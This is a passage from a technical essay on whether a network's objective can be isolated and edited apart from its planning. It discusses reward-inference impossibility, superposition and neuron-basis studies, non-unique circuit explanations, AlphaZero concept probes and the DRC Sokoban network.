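An attempt to change a network's objective can fail because the same parts of the network implement both its planning and its objective, or because the researchers divided the network in the wrong place. Several divisions might also describe the network equally well, in which case the boundary between search and evaluation would partly depend on which description the researchers chose.

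### One policy, many planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem for behaviour. They ask whether an observer could infer what people want from what they do, given that people often choose badly. They treat a planner *p* as a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, which gives an action for every state. The observer knows the whole policy and has to find the pair (p, R) that produced it.

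The first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward, some planner turns that reward into π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π.

Suppose the agent in the five-square corridor steps left from every square. At least four pairs explain this behavior. The last column shows what each agent would do from square 2 if someone replaced its reward function with one that gives 1 for entering square 4 and 0 otherwise.

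| Planner | Original reward | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the discounted total | 1 for entering square 0 | Goes right |
| Minimizes the discounted total | −1 for entering square 0 | Never enters square 4 |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for every step left | Has no preference |
| Always steps left | 0 everywhere | Goes left |

All four agents make the same moves before the replacement, but only the first heads for square 4 afterward. Redirecting a planner depends on what it does with other rewards, which its policy for one reward doesn't show.

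The usual way to choose between explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last two pairs in the table take hardly more than the policy to write down, which makes them about as simple as a pair can be. The second pair is about as simple as the first, since it only adds two minus signs. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then

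(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Simplicity therefore can't be used to distinguish an agent's reward from its opposite. This result assumes a programming language that expresses such basic operations briefly, since a contrived language could make any chosen pair short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the pair people would consider correct for a human is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify all of that person's biases.

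The argument carries over to the Leela network if we look only at its moves. "A player who tries to win" is a short description, but it doesn't predict the moves where the network retreats its queen instead of forcing mate. A planner that ignores its reward and copies the network predicts every move. More observation doesn't help, because the observer in the theorem already knows the complete policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that can't come from observation.

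Researchers with access to a network's internals can also change an internal quantity and observe the new policy, which is how the table separates the four agents. The minus signs then stop mattering, because even if a network stores costs instead of rewards, researchers can test whether raising or lowering the stored value for an outcome makes the network favor it. But they can do this only if they know which activations hold the reward.

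### Features that share neurons

Superposition could make those activations hard to isolate. It means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. For example, two neurons can hold three features with these directions:

- first feature: (1, 0)
- second feature: (−0.5, 0.87)
- third feature: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results. When only the second feature is active, its reading is about 1 and the other two are about −0.5. The next layer can discard the negative readings. This works well if the features rarely occur together.

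Suppose a researcher deletes the first feature by setting the first neuron to zero. The second feature's reading then falls from 1 to about 0.75. If the first feature represented "this push leaves a box stuck" and the second represented "there is a wall ahead", editing the network's evaluation would also weaken its transition model.

Two features can share neurons and still be edited separately. Suppose two neurons represent only two features, with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), so that each feature uses both neurons. Adding (1, 1) to the activations raises the first feature's reading by 2 and leaves the second's unchanged. An edit that changes only one feature's reading exists whenever that feature's direction is not a linear combination of the others. The Leela network has 768 numbers per square, so it has enough room to keep two features separate, but perhaps not thousands.

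Researchers disagree about how common superposition is. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread its main evidence. In the image network InceptionV1, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated ones.

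Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that begin responding to related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

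Two studies from November 2026 support parts of this view. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examined both what activates each neuron in a language model and what the neuron adds to the model's output. It found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. It still found some neurons with several unrelated functions. Earlier that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis for explaining a model as the features extracted by separately trained networks.

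Even if most neurons have one function, changing an objective may require editing many of them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test by Tigges and colleagues on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

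An edit can also hide something without removing it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined methods meant to make language models forget hazardous knowledge, and most of them appeared only to conceal it. Someone who edited a Sokoban network to prefer walls would therefore need to check that the old preference for targets doesn't return on unusual levels.

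All these results come from image and language models. They concern the neurons inside feed-forward steps, while the evidence for look-ahead in the Leela network comes mostly from attention heads and the vectors for whole squares. Even a neuron with one clear meaning can combine planning with evaluation. The DRC's path channels, for example, have clear meanings, but the same activation represents a step of the plan and helps determine whether that step stays in the plan.

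### Several valid explanations of one network

Researchers who understand every neuron in a network may still disagree about which algorithm it uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards of evidence lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations.

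One common approach is to find a circuit, a part of the network that does the task by itself, and then interpret its neurons. The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, they could assign logic gates to a circuit's neurons in about 536 ways that fit the activations, which gives 45,543 explanations in total. The other approach starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that act as its intermediate steps, even when someone changes those steps. The researchers tried two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

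When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four gates. Game networks might also have fewer explanations, because they have to handle a huge variety of positions with the same weights. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

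Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about the approach that starts with an algorithm. That approach uses an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Researchers replace one variable with its value from another input, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network produce the same output. The theorem is that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, roughly because the map can carry out the algorithm itself. It assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce any output given suitable activations.

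In the experiments, a language model had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. With complex maps, the supposed algorithm perfectly fitted even models with random weights, which can't do this task. The fit broke down when the test sentences used names that were not in the data used to fit the map. With simple linear maps, the fit followed the model's real ability much more closely during training, but Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify preferring linear maps.

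With a flexible enough map, someone could find a separate objective in the DRC whether or not it has one. The main Sokoban results are fairly safe from this problem because Bush and colleagues used small linear probes, and researchers can read and edit the path channels directly, without a map. Taufeeque and colleagues found that direct edits work better than edits based on probes. Editing the channels for agent movement changed the agent's next action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probes. For box movement, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%.

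Several proposed remedies would make claims about a network's parts easier to test. Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the map where there is reason to, weighing its accuracy against its complexity, and testing it on new kinds of input. Choosing the smallest circuit is not enough, since size did not single out one explanation in the XOR experiments. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. Their title refers to a study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. The scans appeared to show responses because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

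According to *Position* (2026), researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Two of the assumptions behind activation patching are that the chosen components account for every relevant pathway and that patching doesn't activate a dormant one. The first fails for an edit to a single cheese channel in the maze network, because the cheese's location is spread over at least eleven channels.

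*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the level of description. When an explanation uses individual neurons as its variables, several sets of neurons can each account for the same behaviour. A stricter standard requires higher-level states that are enough to predict what happens next without lower-level details. For the DRC, this would mean predicting the next plan from the board and the current plan alone. The simplified formula for the path channels is a step toward that, but many channels still have no clear meaning.

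Researchers may not need a unique explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues point out that, for practical purposes, it may be enough for an explanation to predict behaviour and allow control. This standard suits redirecting, because an editor needs only one division of the network that works. The division still has to predict the results of edits other than those used to find it. For example, if the DRC's extension kernels form a general route planner, the network should pass the test proposed earlier, of editing its target channels to mark an ordinary floor square. The result of this experiment doesn't depend on how researchers choose to describe the network.

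### Material and king safety in AlphaZero

Chess programmers have been writing evaluation functions for decades, and the concepts in them are candidates for the evaluation part of a network. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero's network, where a body of 20 convolutional layers (strictly, blocks of several convolutions each) feeds both a policy output and a value output. The concepts included material, king safety, mobility and threats, as Stockfish 8 calculates them, and 116 others that the researchers defined. For each concept, they trained linear probes on every layer at many stages of training, with a penalty that made each probe use only a few of the layer's 16,384 activations.

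Linear probes could read many concepts from the trained network. After ten layers, a probe explained more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's total score, so something close to a full evaluation exists halfway through the shared body. Probes for threats and material balance did best in early layers and much worse in later ones. The network may use these concepts as intermediate results and then discard them, or it may store them in a form that a linear probe can't read. But probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate improved throughout the network, which McGrath and colleagues take as evidence that it looks at least one move ahead.

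A separate analysis related the concepts to the value output, and it did so by stage of training, not by layer. The researchers calculated each concept *c* directly from the board and fitted the value output *v* with a weighted sum:

v ≈ b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Early in training, material had most of the weight. King safety and mobility became important only relatively late.

Even together, the two analyses don't support the conclusion that the value output uses king safety information from a particular layer. The formula's concepts are computed from the board, so its weights describe which positions the value output rates highly. The weights could be the same even if the network never represented king safety separately. The probes do examine the layers, but McGrath and colleagues stress that probes measure correlation, not causation.

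"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" reports a finding that suggests evaluation and look-ahead are mixed in the middle of the network. It examines the positions where a probe trained to predict Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's tenth layer was most wrong. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe rated White's position too highly, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the next capture into account. The evaluation that the probe reads from the network therefore seems to include some consequences of the next move.

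These concepts are difficult to test causally because they depend on one another. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king. Moving the queen out of danger would expose the king to check, so changing one concept on the board changes another. Editing the network's activations avoids this but may push the network into states it never normally enters.

Later steering experiments on the Leela network added some causal evidence by showing that directions based on Stockfish's concepts can change its moves in useful ways. But *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, in which a placebo direction had a larger effect than the real one, also found in both sizes of network tested that probes read pins best at a different layer from the one where patching has the most effect. McGrath and colleagues' maps of where each concept is most readable may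 therefore not show where AlphaZero uses it.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players may not have. In one set of positions, AlphaZero gains space and improves its position on the king's side instead of winning back material. The study also links one of AlphaZero's concepts to active rooks and a less safe king. Such concepts span several of Stockfish's human-defined categories, so those categories may not match how AlphaZero divides an evaluation. The concepts also combine judgements with plans, such as bringing a rook into play. None of this work has found an evaluation in the shared body that someone could replace without damaging the look-ahead.

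### Networks that repeat one computation

The DRC has been easier to take apart than the chess networks, partly because of its design. Both the DRC and transformers apply the same weights at every square, so this alone doesn't explain why. Two other differences probably matter more.

The first is how far information travels at once. The DRC's routes grow one square at a time, so they leave a trace at each square that researchers can read or change. Information also spreads gradually through AlphaZero's convolutional network. McGrath and colleagues explain that its earliest layers can reveal only captures by pieces close to the queen, because a bishop's long diagonal takes several layers to cross. In the Leela network, one attention head can span the board, so an intermediate step may never appear. The strength of a head's connection between two squares also depends on what they contain, so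 the same head can do different things in different positions.

The second difference is that the DRC reuses its layers, so changing one kernel changes a rule at every stage of planning. Changing how the Leela network uses rook moves might require editing many separate rook heads consistently. AlphaZero's network is convolutional but doesn't reuse its layers, so it has the same disadvantage.

Even the DRC has duplicate channels, with three to six for box moves in each direction, and many of its kernels match the idealized pattern only approximately, with a square shifted or added. Its design makes mechanisms easier to find but doesn't force planning and evaluation into different ones. A transformer could conceivably separate them more, in a form that is harder to recognize.

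Some of the DRC's apparent advantage may also come from Sokoban itself. A plan in Sokoban is largely a set of routes, which fits well on a grid, and there is no opponent whose replies the network has to predict. A fairer comparison would train a DRC and a transformer on the same Sokoban levels, then measure how many weights in each must change to alter one rule of movement, and how much this disturbs the network's choice of targets.
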